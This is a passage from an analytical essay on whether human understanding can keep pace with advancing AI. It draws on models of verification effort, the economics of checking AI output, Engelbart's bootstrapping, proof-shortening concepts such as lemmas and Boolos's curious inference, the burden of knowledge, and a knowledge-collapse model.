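where the three c's are the costs per decision of verification, correction and decomposition. Better agents reduce the numbers in the bracket. But unless all four reach zero, twice the task still takes twice the effort.

Liang simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions and fitted the exponent α in the relation effort ∝ E^α, where E is task size. An exponent of 1 means effort is proportional to task size, while 0.5 would mean a task four times as large needs only twice the effort.

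| Simulated agent | Share of novel decisions | Exponent | Human effort per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 10% | 0.999 | 0.38 |
| Weaker | 30% | 1.004 | 0.84 |
| Weaker | 80% | 1.002 | 1.99 |
| Stronger | 30% | 1.004 | 0.36 |

The weaker agent gets 30 percent of novel decisions right and the stronger one 70 percent. The stronger agent also catches most of its own mistakes and needs less checking. At the same level of novelty, the stronger agent cuts human effort by more than half but does not change the exponent.

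This isn't independent evidence, because Liang's model assumes the proportionality. Every simulated decision has the same chance of being novel and the same effort assumptions, so total effort has to rise in proportion to the number of decisions. Readers can calculate the results by hand. For the weaker agent at 30 percent novelty, the 0.84 in the table is the sum of 0.30 per decision for specification, 0.05 for checking and 0.49 for correction. Liang acknowledges this, calling the derivation "essentially bookkeeping" and saying that the simulations do not prove the model.

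For the stronger agent, specification accounts for 0.30 of the remaining 0.36 of effort. Making that agent perfectly reliable would therefore reduce the person's effort by only another sixth, unless fewer decisions were novel.

Applying this to understanding takes some care, because Liang's ν measures what the agent doesn't know about the person's wishes, whereas the comprehension gap depends on what people don't know about the agent's results. An agent that guessed everyone's wishes perfectly would eliminate specification without teaching anyone anything. Verification is the part of the model that applies best to understanding. If people have to give some attention to a fixed share of everything they understand, and their hours are fixed, they can add only a fixed amount to their understanding each year. This is the linear growth that the learning equation gives when φ is 0. A better tool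 increases the yearly amount, but growth remains linear.

### Where the proportionality could fail

Liang's model treats decisions as independent, but in practice knowledge has a hierarchy, and one high-level idea can settle many details. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by human cognition*, shows how much this can help. Suppose someone has to find one concept among a million and can compare at most ten at a time. Without organization, they might have to check all million. If the concepts are in groups of ten, the groups are in larger groups of ten, and so on, they need six levels with ten comparisons each, or 60 in total. With this hierarchy, the effort rises only with the logarithm of the number of concepts.

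Aenugu thinks human limits push mathematicians to build such hierarchies. John Napier, for example, developed logarithms after complaining that long multiplications were tedious and full of errors. Matrix notation lets a person write any number of linear equations as Ax = b and work with them as one object.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in Mathlib, a big library of formal mathematics. Xie and Alanwar report an analysis in which the length of a definition, written out in full, grows exponentially with the number of layers beneath it, while its length in the library stays about the same. Someone who knows those layers can therefore understand a statement that would be too long to follow if spelled out.

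Liang answers that hierarchy can reduce specification by a large constant factor but leaves the total nearly proportional to the size of the task. Liang does not derive this, and the Mathlib example makes it doubtful as a general rule. However, Aenugu's logarithm applies to finding one concept in a hierarchy that already exists. Someone has to build the hierarchy, and a person who wanted to learn all million concepts would still have to learn each one.

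The constant-factor case depends largely on whether AI produces mostly new ideas or mostly long consequences of a few ideas. People could follow a thousand-page proof fairly quickly if it rested on three new concepts and a lot of routine calculation. If every page needed its own trick, as Queloz and Beckmann's idea of opaque understanding suggests might happen, effort would grow with the number of pages. The assumption that every page would need its own trick is probably the weakest point in the case, because mathematicians have often found a short idea that replaced a long calculation.

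The number of questions would also stop being proportional to the number of decisions, E, if the agent learned during the task. Liang assumes that an agent knows as much about the person's wishes at the end of a task as at the beginning. Suppose instead that the chance of needing to ask about the t-th decision is 1/t, so that the agent always asks about the first decision but has only a one in a hundred chance of asking about the hundredth. The expected number of questions is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/E, which grows like the logarithm of E. A task of a thousand decisions needs about 7.5 questions on average, and a task of a million needs about 14.4.

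Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail, but wrote in March 2026 that no existing system learned this way. It would also affect only specification. If checking still took 0.05 units per decision, as it does for Liang's weaker agent, the million-decision task would need 14 units of specification and 50,000 units of checking.

### The cost of producing and the cost of checking

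Economists have described the same imbalance in terms of prices. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), start from a fixed budget of human time and compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate a task is

c_A = ℋ / (K_C · (A + K_IP))

Here ℋ is the complexity of the task (not human understanding, H), K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge and K_IP is private knowledge such as a company's own data. Doubling computing power halves the cost. The cost for a person to verify the result is

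c_H = w(S_nm) · t_fb / S_nm

The feedback time, t_fb, is how long it takes to find out whether the result was right. A programmer learns about a compiler error in milliseconds, while an investor in a new company may wait years. S_nm is the verifier's accumulated experience, which helps them foresee outcomes, and w is their wage, which depends on that experience. An expert with twice the experience can check the work in half the time, but if they charge three times as much per hour, verification costs more.

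Catalini and colleagues then count tasks. Agent measurability, m_A, is the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a person's wage. Human measurability, m_H, is the share that a person can verify within the available budget. The "measurability gap" is the difference:

Δm = m_A − m_H

If AI can affordably do 80 percent of tasks and people can affordably verify 50 percent, the gap is 0.3. The gap can understate the problem, because the tasks people can verify may not be the ones AI does. If both shares were 50 percent but had no tasks in common, the gap would be zero even though nobody could verify anything AI did. Catalini and colleagues therefore also track the overlap, which they call the verifiable share.

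A more accurate AI doesn't necessarily reduce the time people spend checking its work. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models projects that a person sets up, AI attempts and the person then reviews. The reviewer can't tell in advance which results are wrong, so they have to check every project, including those that AI got right.

The two formulas include computing power only in the cost to automate, which, like Liang's proportionality, is an assumption. If AI simulations gave people faster feedback, or let them gain ten years' experience in one, the cost to verify would also fall as AI improved. Catalini and colleagues expect simulated practice to shorten the path to mastery and want governments and companies to invest in it. Their formulas describe what happens if nobody invests, or if simulated practice soon stops helping. The formulas also concern checking, which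 is narrower than understanding.

### Machine checking as a substitute for understanding

Perhaps people don't need to follow AI's reasoning if a program can check it. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, accepts that AI will sometimes produce work that no available person can verify. It recommends automated testing and formal verification for those cases, because human review would be only for show. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) shares the constant-factor case's premise that human capacity to review papers is fixed while the number of claims rises. It concludes that AI should take over much of the auditing, for example by running the code behind a paper and repeating experiments with different random seeds.

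This reply is right about checking the steps of an argument. A proof checker can verify a formal proof of any length that a computer can handle, and the machine-checked proofs of 2026 show that this works for some of the hardest results in mathematics. Proof checking can bring the cost of verification in Liang's formula close to zero and reduce the cost of correction, since agents can find and fix many of their own errors. It also cuts the feedback time in the formula of Catalini and colleagues to almost nothing. Having one AI model review another is a weaker safeguard because the two may share blind spots, and Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence.

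But a proof checker cannot check whether the statement is the one people wanted. *HAIF* points out that a developer who couldn't write the best possible sorting program can still verify that one works, but the developer has to know what "works" means. If the test requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass, so the test must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Such an omission is easy to spot for sorting, but spotting one for a new mathematical object or a hospital's scheduling system may take real understanding.

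*Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) shows how much work checking an AI-generated result can take. Its authors used GPT-5.4 Pro to find a counterexample concerning AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak predictors into a strong one, and a computer certificate confirmed the result. The model spent about half of its total time constructing and refining the counterexample, much of it on repeated passes between the first candidate and a statement that the certificate could check. Asking models to criticize the solution reduced the number of false claims but missed some errors. People still had to review a long and intricate argument, which the authors found extremely tedious.

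Checking a result also doesn't explain why it holds or what follows from it. AI could change a theorem's conditions one at a time and verify each answer, but this would give people a longer list of facts. They would still need an explanation to predict the next one.

Someone also has to decide what to ask next. Liang argues that in new work people often discover what they want only when they see partial results, so they cannot write the whole specification in advance. AI can also propose questions, possibly better ones, but people who cannot follow the results have little basis for choosing among its proposals, even when every proof is correct.

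## The case that AI tools raise the growth rate of understanding

People who expect AI tools to raise the growth rate of understanding can accept that human thought has a fixed speed, because better concepts let people achieve more in an hour of thought. Archimedes devoted a whole treatise to finding the area under a parabola. A student who has learned calculus can find it in a minute or two without thinking any faster than he did.

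Such gains could compound in three ways. What people already understand can help them learn more and build better tools (represented by the feedback exponent φ). The AI behind an explanation tool can keep improving (represented by the tool exponent θ). A new concept can also shorten an argument by more than any fixed factor, which could raise either exponent. People keep pace with AI in the long run if θ and φ add up to at least 1, so none of the three has to be enough by itself.

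### Engelbart's bootstrapping

The idea of tools that help people build better tools is older than the personal computer. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart (1962) proposed using computers to help people understand problems that were too complex for them. He started from a limit much like the one in the constant-factor case, which is that the human mind moves in small steps. People solve large problems anyway because their culture gives them four ways to arrange small steps into long sequences. Engelbart listed these as physical tools (including computers), language and its concepts, methods of working, and training. All four can improve even if the steps stay small.

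Engelbart planned to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to pursue the next ones. He wanted to start with computer programmers, partly because his own researchers would be writing programs. Four to six people would build tools for the kind of programming their research required, then use those tools to build the next set. He called this the plan's "regenerative" feature.

To put it into the learning equation, suppose the tool multiplier depends on what people understand:

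k = a · H^β

Here a is a constant, and β (beta) measures how strongly better understanding leads to better tools. Substituting this for k gives

dH/dt = a · r · H^(φ+β)

Bootstrapping therefore adds β to the feedback exponent. If φ is 0.5, understanding grows exponentially when β is also 0.5, that is, when people who understand four times as much build tools that are twice as good. With a smaller β, people still learn faster than they would without bootstrapping, but the growth rate of their understanding eventually falls.

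Thirty years later, in *Toward High-Performance Organizations* (1992), Engelbart divided an organization's work into three activities. A is the organization's main business, such as making cars. B improves A, for example by redesigning the assembly line, and C improves B, for example by teaching the designers better methods. An investment in A gives a "one-shot boost". An investment in B raises the rate at which A improves, and an investment in C raises the rate at which that rate increases. Engelbart called these effects "single and double compounding".

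"Compounding" is too strong a word for this part of the scheme. Suppose an organization starts at 100 points and B adds 10 points a year, which gives a straight line. If C raises B's yearly contribution by another 10 points every year, the organization's total after t years is

100 + 10t + 5t²

With C, it has 700 points after ten years, compared with 200 without. But its growth rate peaks at 23 percent in the fourth year and falls to 16 percent after ten years, 6 percent after thirty and 2 percent after a hundred. The learning equation gives the same long-run pattern when φ is 0.5. A fourth activity that improved C would correspond to a φ of two-thirds, and φ would stay below 1 however many levels were added.

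Growth becomes exponential only if the people doing the improving can use their own improvements. Engelbart assumed this "to a significant extent". He wanted organizations to begin by improving their ability to develop and apply knowledge, because A, B and C all depend on it. AI explanation tools fit that description well because the people who build them also have a lot to learn.

We don't know how strong the feedback is. Engelbart (2003), in *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, conceded that the returns on B eventually fall off and recommended investing in C for that reason, but the returns on C could fall off too. The gain he predicted in 1962 also looks more like a level effect. He saw no reason why people's intellectual effectiveness shouldn't gain as much as their mobility had since they relied on horses and sailboats. Jet airliners are about fifty times as fast as horses, but they fly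 no faster today than they did in 1962.

### Why few tools have compounded

In *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?* (2019), Matuschak and Nielsen, who design software for learning and thinking, concluded that computers had been far less transformative than language or writing. When asked in 2006 how much of his vision had come true, Engelbart joked that it was "about 2.8 percent". A response to the essay objects that language is the wrong standard and that even Engelbart never claimed computers would match it. That seems fair, but if tools for thought compounded strongly, their effect should be obvious by almost any standard after sixty years.

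Matuschak and Nielsen blame the way people develop such tools. New tools for thought are expensive to invent but cheap to copy, so companies invest too little in them. Adobe, for example, spent heavily on its design programs, and the makers of Sketch and Figma reproduced many of the best features without paying for the research. They also consider the usual practice of interviewing users and refining the product too shallow, because the most powerful tools contain new discoveries about their subject.

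A third problem is that the work doesn't accumulate. *Ratcheting progress in tools for thought* argues that a real field would have a growing body of shared methods, so that each project could build on earlier ones. Matuschak adds in *Tech industry culture rarely produces transformative tools for thought* that toolmakers usually have no connection to people doing serious work with the tool. Engelbart's plan would have avoided this separation because his researchers used the tools they built.

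If these explanations are right, β has been low for reasons that AI could change. AI makes software much cheaper to write, so a mathematician or biologist can build a tool for their own research without waiting for a company to do it. But AI also makes software cheaper to copy, which weakens the incentive to invest in a difficult idea.

Engelbart also blamed the market's preference for ease of use. A tricycle is easier to ride than a bicycle, but anyone who learns to ride a bicycle can go much faster. In his 2003 talk he complained that a major website had dropped some of its more powerful search tools because test users found them hard. Companies that sell AI tutors are under the same pressure, and learners may prefer an explanation that feels easy to one that teaches them more.

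Matuschak and Nielsen's own tool shows how a level effect can look like exponential growth. *Quantum Country* is an online introduction to quantum computing with 112 questions embedded in its first essay. Readers answer them again after a few days, then after two weeks, a month and so on. Six rounds of review take about 95 minutes, on top of roughly four hours of reading. By then, readers have gone an average of 54 days between successful answers to each question. In a small two-week test, accuracy rose from 89 to 96 percent among 16 readers who reviewed a set of questions, and fell from 91 to 87 percent among 25 who did not.

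Matuschak and Nielsen describe this as an exponential return on effort, though they acknowledge that the pattern might disappear if reviews started with a gap of two months. The exponential growth is in how long people remember the answers. In the learning equation, better memory reduces the share of understanding that people lose each year. In the earlier example with φ = 0 and no tool, halving that loss from 2 percent to 1 percent would double the level at which understanding stops growing, from 500 points to 1,000. This gain is valuable but happens only once. Better memory would raise the growth rate only if people who remembered more also learned the next subject much faster, which again depends on φ.

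### When the explainer improves too

Tools such as *Quantum Country* improve only when someone redesigns them, whereas an AI tutor can improve whenever the model behind it does. The mathematician David Bessis has predicted that formal mathematics will split into an intelligible layer and a layer of correct results that no human has understood. In an online discussion of his essay, one commenter replied that the split would probably be temporary, because if AI systems became better than people at mathematics, they could easily make those results readable too, up to the limits of what people can take in.

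An AI system that has found a proof can also work through examples, answer questions and drop a condition to show what goes wrong. It can try many versions of an explanation and keep the ones that help. Engelbart similarly expected in 1962 that computers would store structures nobody could read directly, and would display a "comprehensible image" of whatever feature a person wanted to examine. Better models will probably be better at all of this, so θ is likely to be above 0.

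It could still be well below 1. A program can check a proof automatically, which gives AI companies an easy, reliable way to score models they are training to find proofs. Explanations have no comparable check, because the test is whether a person can use the idea later. Bessis complains that AI-written formal proofs are correct but contain few abstractions that a mathematician could use elsewhere.

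The commenter also concedes a limit, the ceiling Hmax from the earlier equations. The commenter suggests getting past it by enhancing people until they can absorb the results directly, but that would take much more than an explanation tool.

Even without a ceiling, an improving tool would have to become extremely effective. Suppose both exponents are 0.5, the tool starts with a tenfold effect, and AI reasoning doubles every six months. After ten years, AI reasoning will have doubled twenty times, and the tool multiplier will be 10 · 2¹⁰, or about 10,000. A lesson that takes an hour without the tool would then take about a third of a second. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second, the learner could take in three or four bits in that time.

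Changing the exponents doesn't avoid the problem. To keep pace for ten years at that rate, people would have to increase their understanding about a millionfold. If their hours stayed the same, they would have to learn about a million times as many points per hour. The two exponents only determine how much of that increase comes from the tool and how much from existing knowledge. Nobody can read a million times faster, so each sentence would have to convey a million times as much, which a good concept can sometimes make possible.

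### How lemmas shorten proofs

A lemma is an intermediate result that a mathematician proves once and can then use any number of times. Suppose a theorem uses a lemma twice, that lemma uses an earlier one twice, and so on through a chain of twenty lemmas. The proof then has 21 short parts, whereas a proof without lemmas would include the argument for the earliest one 2²⁰ times, or about a million.

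Each lemma in such a chain doubles the length of the written-out argument a learner can follow. Someone who learns lemmas at a fixed rate therefore makes exponential progress, measured in the steps those lemmas replace, even though the number of lemmas they know grows only linearly. Measured in steps, people who learned two such lemmas a year would keep up with a machine that doubled the length of its arguments every six months. A tool that taught them lemmas ten times faster would raise that growth rate tenfold. This is a strong reply to the constant-factor case because it accepts that people learn new ideas at a fixed rate.

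Lemmas can shorten proofs by far more than this. Logicians call the use of a lemma a "cut", and Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that in pure logic one can always rewrite a proof without cuts. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found families of theorems whose proofs stay fairly short with lemmas, while the shortest proofs without them grow like a tower of exponentials: 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and then a number with nearly 20,000 digits.

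### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Kurt Gödel described a related effect in 1936, when he compared systems of arithmetic of increasing strength. One system can talk about numbers, the next about sets of numbers as well, and the next about sets of those sets. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, gives the theorem in this form. Take any computable function g, such as g(x) = 1,000x or g(x) = 2^x. There are infinitely many statements for which

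length of shortest proof in the weaker system > g(length of shortest proof in the stronger system)

If the stronger system has a proof of length 50, the weaker system's shortest proof is longer than 50,000 with the first function and longer than a million billion with the second. Since g can grow as fast as we like, no fixed factor limits the saving.

The standard example is a statement about itself: "This statement has no proof in the weaker system with fewer than a googolplex symbols." (A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) If the weaker system had such a proof, it would have proved a false statement. So if the system is reliable, no such proof exists, and the statement is true. The weaker system can prove it by checking that no string below that length is a proof, but this takes far more than a googolplex symbols. A stronger system that can prove the weaker one consistent can prove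 the statement with a short argument like the one in this paragraph.

### Boolos's curious inference

Nobody would want to know that theorem for its own sake. The logician George Boolos published a more natural case in 1987, in *A Curious Inference*. It has five premises about whole numbers, written here in ordinary notation:

1. f(n, 1) = 2
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))
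4. The number 1 has the property D.
5. If x has D, then x + 1 has D.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. The function f grows extremely fast because each row repeats the operation of the row before:

| n | f(n, x) | f(n, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x | 8 |
| 2 | 2^x | 16 |
| 3 | A tower of x 2s | 65,536 |
| 4 | Repeated towers | A tower of 65,536 2s |

The conclusion is easy to see because 1 has D, and whenever a number has D, so does the next, so every whole number has D, including f(5, 5). But first-order logic, the standard system for reasoning about individual objects, cannot quantify over properties, so it cannot express "every number reachable from 1 by adding 1". A direct first-order proof has to apply premise 5 repeatedly to show that 2 has D, then 3, then 4, all the way up to f(5, 5). Boolos calculated that any proof in the first-order system he considered has at least f(4, 4) symbols.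 As Ketland points out, that number is a tower of exponentials 65,536 levels high, which far exceeds the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Second-order logic can also talk about properties, and there the proof fits on less than a page. It depends on two definitions. A property is *inductive* if 1 has it and it always passes from x to x + 1. A number is *reachable* if it has every inductive property. The proof then goes as follows:

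1. The number 1 is reachable, and if x is reachable, so is x + 1.
2. In row 1, f starts at 2 and goes up by 2 each time, so f(1, x) is reachable whenever x is.
3. Suppose the same is true of row n. Row n + 1 also starts at 2, and premise 3 gets each later value by applying row n to the value before it. Every value in row n + 1 is therefore reachable too.
4. Using step 3 four times extends the result from row 1 to row 5. Since 5 is reachable, f(5, 5) is reachable.
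5. Premises 4 and 5 make D an inductive property, and a reachable number has every inductive property. So f(5, 5) has D.

The proof never calculates f(5, 5), and it would hardly change if the conclusion were about f(500, 500).

Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave Boolos's problem to automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by applying logical rules. None could solve it without help. The researchers then added two definitions, one for inductive properties and one for the claim that a value of f is reachable. With these, three provers found short proofs within the five-minute limit, and the fastest, E, took about 14 seconds. When the researchers combined the two definitions into one, E took a fraction of a second. The provers needed only the definitions and found the intermediate lemmas themselves.

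Provers of this kind have trouble inventing definitions because their designers built them to avoid cuts, which makes the search more manageable but also excludes short proofs. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) still describes the key definition as something a person supplies. This is weak evidence about AI in general, since the large models that proved major conjectures in 2026 work differently. Even for ordinary provers, the 2022 paper suggests a general method. When a problem defines a function step by step, the method introduces the smallest set that contains the starting point and is closed under the steps.

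### Positional numerals

Written numbers are a more familiar example of how notation can change the way work grows with problem size. The table shows how many symbols a number takes in three systems, assuming M (1,000) is the largest Roman numeral.

| Number | Tally marks | Roman numerals | Hindu-Arabic numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 1,000 | 1 | 4 |
| One million | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 7 |
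| One billion | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

For these numbers, Roman numerals are a thousand times shorter than tally marks, but this is only a constant-factor gain, because their length still grows in proportion to the number. Hindu-Arabic numerals are positional, so their length grows logarithmically, and a number a thousand times as large takes only three more digits.

The same is true of arithmetic. Matuschak and Nielsen point out that a person uses 2 + 3 = 5 to add both 72 and 83, where the 2 and 3 are ones, and 27 and 38, where they are tens. Someone who knows the hundred sums of two single digits and how to carry can therefore add numbers of any length. They think that anyone who invented this system starting from Roman numerals would have to be both a great mathematician and a great designer. They also see the discovery of new tools for thought as one of the most promising uses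 of AI.

### How often a concept saves this much

Gödel's theorem proves that dramatic savings exist, but not that they are common. There are infinitely many square numbers too, but only one in a thousand of the numbers up to a million is a square. The theorem also gives no method for finding the statements people would care about.

Another result from 1936 limits the savings. Alonzo Church showed that no program can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it has a proof. If every short theorem had a proof below some computable length, a program could decide this by checking all candidates up to that length. So any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic has short theorems whose shortest proofs are enormous. A stronger system shortens some of these proofs, but the same limit applies to its own theorems.

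Mathematicians have usually shortened proofs by constant factors. Paolo Ruffini's 1799 argument that no general formula solves fifth-degree equations took 500 pages and had a gap, and Niels Henrik Abel published a six-page proof in 1824. Emanuel Lasker's 98-page proof of a theorem in algebra now takes less than a page. Heisuke Hironaka's 216-page 1964 proof of resolution of singularities now takes 10 to 20. These proofs became roughly ten to a hundred times shorter, some of them over decades. Other proofs remain very long. The classification of finite simple groups fills more than 10,000 pages, and a computer proof from 2016 took up 200 terabytes.

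Savings like those in Boolos's example are also relative to a way of reasoning that people don't use. Ketland gives the case of 100 people who each live in one of 99 houses, so at least two must share a house. A proof in first-order logic without numbers or sets would probably need more than 100 million symbols. With these concepts, the proof takes a few lines, and people with no mathematical training find the conclusion obvious. They already have these concepts, so an AI tutor cannot give them that saving again.

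A short proof may also depend on a lot of earlier learning. Pierre Deligne's final paper on the Weil conjectures, a set of problems connecting geometry and number theory, was about 30 pages, but Deligne estimated that the background results it used came to about 2,000 pages. That background is worth learning if it helps with hundreds of other theorems. Learning the background to an AI-generated proof would save people much less work later if each proof had its own special concepts.

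The growth rate therefore depends on a steady supply of concepts that people can reuse. One new concept, even one as good as positional numerals, gives a level effect. If people learn q new concepts a year and each one multiplies their reach by b, their understanding grows at the rate

q · ln(b)

If people gain two concepts a year that each double their reach, their reach grows at a rate of 1.39 per year, the same as an AI frontier that doubles every six months. If AI doubled every three months, people would need four such concepts a year, or two that each quadrupled their reach. The growth rate of people's reach would fall if later concepts helped less than earlier ones.

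AI could improve the supply. A program can measure the length of a formal proof, so a company could train a model to look for definitions that shorten many proofs at once. This looks like the most promising route to a high θ, because the AI would do the searching and people would only have to learn the results. But short formal proofs can be cryptic, so the model would also have to choose definitions that people find natural. Learning can also be slow. Hindu-Arabic numerals took centuries to replace Roman ones in European bookkeeping, although schools and the internet would spread a new idea much faster today.

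AI systems can also use any concept they find, so a new concept may push the frontier further ahead while it helps people catch up. It narrows the gap only if it helps people more than it helps machines. That may often happen, because people can keep only a few things in mind at once, whereas a computer can easily work through a million routine steps. On Boolos's problem, though, a computer needs the concept as much as people do, because the proof without it is too long for any computer ever to write out.

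## The case that human understanding levels off or declines

A better concept helps only the people who learn it. The growth-rate case assumes that people will keep understanding more as explanations improve. But people may be able to absorb only so much help, and their understanding is lost when they retire or die. Some may also stop learning once a machine can give them the answer.

### How much another explanation adds

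Nettasinghe and Zhao's model, mentioned earlier for its ceiling on skill, describes an online archive such as Wikipedia, the AI models that train on it, and the people who learn from both. Studying the archive pulls people's average skill toward a ceiling, AI answers add to it, and forgetting and turnover reduce it. The boost from AI answers depends on how accurate they are and on

S(Q) = Q / (Q + Qsat)

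Q is the volume of questions people ask, and Qsat is the volume that gives half the maximum benefit. Nettasinghe and Zhao set Qsat to 500 in their main simulations. The table shows how much benefit doubling the supply of answers adds with that setting.

| Questions (Q) | S before doubling | S after doubling | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 83% |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 5,000 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 5% |

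When people ask few questions, doubling the number nearly doubles the benefit. Going from 5,000 questions to 10,000 adds less than the extra 50 did in the first row, and no number of answers can raise S above 1.

The ceiling on skill has a similar shape. It depends on the archive's size multiplied by its quality, and it cannot exceed 100 points. With the numbers in the main simulations, doubling that product from 300 to 600 raises the ceiling from 50 points to 65, but doubling it from 3,000 to 6,000 raises the ceiling only from 89 to 94.

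Nettasinghe and Zhao assumed the shapes of these curves because research on learning often finds diminishing returns, but they did not estimate them from data on people using AI. They fitted only three numbers, all describing how the archive grows, to Wikipedia data from the 33 months on either side of ChatGPT's release. The coefficient for human contributions fell from 0.70 to 0.22, and the one for AI contributions rose from almost zero to 0.96. Even these estimates are indirect, because they used Wikipedia page views to stand in for demand for AI answers and did not observe who wrote each page.

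Saturation is plausible for a fixed subject, because someone who has read a hundred explanations of the same theorem will gain little from another. It is less plausible when the subject keeps growing, because people can ask about something new. The model also doesn't account for explanations that offer more than accuracy, such as one that introduces a concept like positional numerals.

### Each generation starts again

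A proof can last for thousands of years, but each person has to learn it for themselves. Suppose researchers start training at 20, retire at 65 and need 10 years to learn the existing knowledge in their field, which leaves 35 years for new work. If the required background doubles, they have 25 years left, and if it doubles again, they have 5. If the background doubled every 20 years, a tool that made learning ten times faster would offset 66 years of growth. If it grew as fast as an AI frontier that doubles every six months, the tool would offset only the 20 months calculated earlier.

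The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones whose equation for research appears above) argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that this problem already affects innovation. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers can study for longer or specialize more narrowly, but both responses reduce what each person can do alone. In a large set of patent records, he found that inventors' age at first invention, team size, and specialization all rose over time. Teams were also larger and inventors more specialized in fields with more prior knowledge to learn, although age at first invention varied little between fields.

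*Age and Great Invention* (2010) studied Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors. It estimated that they began productive research at about age 23 at the start of the twentieth century and about age 31 at the end. They did not make up for the later start by producing more after early middle age.

*Against the burden of knowledge*, an online essay that disputes the theory, acknowledges much the same trends: older authors, larger teams and fewer people who contribute to several fields. These trends could have other causes. Universities may demand more credentials than the work requires, and cheap travel and email make large teams easier to run. The starting age rose by only eight years over a century in which research grew enormously, so newcomers did not have to learn most of it. Textbooks replaced long arguments with short ones, and specialization let people skip whole fields.

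In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity, which they defined as the growth rate of some result, such as crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip, divided by the number of researchers working on it. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years. The values of φ quoted earlier for the economy and for chips come from these data.

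Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund (2020) found a similar decline among companies in China and Germany, so the pattern is not limited to the United States. The cause is less clear. When a profession grows eighteenfold, the average newcomer may be less suited to the work, which would lower measured productivity even if ideas were no harder to find. The study also measures discovery, and a discovery that was very hard to make can be easy to learn, so the study's results are weaker evidence about human understanding than the rising age of innovators.

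### Sharing understanding across a field

Together, the members of a field can understand far more than any one of them. About a hundred mathematicians worked on the classification of finite simple groups, and probably nobody has ever known all of it in detail. If AI produced ten times as many results, ten times as many specialists could in principle divide them up.

The number of specialists cannot grow nearly as fast as AI reasoning, so each one would cover a smaller share of what is known. More results would then depend on several specialties at once. A team of 5 has 10 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, and a team of 50 has 1,225. Dividing the 50 into five groups of ten, each with a coordinator, reduces this to 235 pairs, but each coordinator must understand their own group's work well enough to explain it to the other four. AI could do some of this translation, which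 may be one of its most useful roles as an explanation tool.

A field can also lose understanding that its members once shared. By the time group theorists were well into writing a shorter second proof of the classification of finite simple groups, many of the people who understood the first proof were near or past retirement. If too few younger mathematicians learn it, the field will lose that understanding even though it still has the proof.

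### The knowledge-collapse model

The worst outcome considered so far is that understanding stops growing. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how understanding could decline even if AI gives good advice and everyone uses it sensibly.

In their model, a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge. A doctor needs general knowledge of diseases, which the whole profession shares, and specific knowledge of the patient, which is useless without the general kind. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what the profession knows. Other doctors get almost all the benefit of that addition, so the benefit does not affect how hard any one doctor works.

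The AI in the basic model supplies only specific knowledge, such as which treatment suits a particular patient. As its advice improves, doctors gain less from working through cases themselves, so they put in less effort and the profession learns less.

General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. Let X be the precision of the community's general knowledge, which is 1 divided by the variance of its best estimate. From one period to the next,

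1/X(next) = 1/(X + c) + Σ²

where c is what people's effort adds and Σ² is the uncertainty that change adds. Suppose Σ² is 0.1 and c is 5. X then stays at 5, because 1/(5 + 5) + 0.1 = 1/5. If AI advice halves people's effort, c is 2.5 and X settles at 3.9. If effort falls by 90 percent, X settles at 2, or 40 percent of its original level. A single drop in effort therefore reduces general knowledge but does not destroy it.

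Collapse requires a feedback loop. When general knowledge (X) declines, specific knowledge becomes less useful, so people have even less reason to make an effort. Whether the decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1 percent. When X is small, the reward is proportional to √X, while the effort needed to maintain X is proportional to X². If X then falls to a quarter, the reward halves, and maintaining the new level takes a sixteenth of the effort.

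| Elasticity of effort | Effort people make | Effort needed | What happens to general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/16 | Recovers |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | Borderline |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/16 | Keeps falling |

If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge always settles at a positive level, although that level is lower when AI is more accurate. If the elasticity is above 4 and AI accuracy is no higher than a threshold, a community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps most of it, while one that starts with too little loses it all. If accuracy exceeds the threshold, general knowledge falls toward zero from any starting point.

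More accurate advice can therefore make people better off at first and worse off later. For communities with an elasticity above 4, Acemoglu and colleagues derive a two-stage policy, which the MIT Stone Center summarizes as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Wider pooling of what people learn always helps in the model, but the accuracy threshold rises only logarithmically with the size of the pool.

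In one extension of the model, AI also produces general knowledge, as it can in fields where a program can check the results. General knowledge then never falls to zero, although more accurate advice still lowers it. This is more reassuring about the quality of decisions than about human understanding, because in the model an archive of verified proofs would count as general knowledge even if nobody could follow them.

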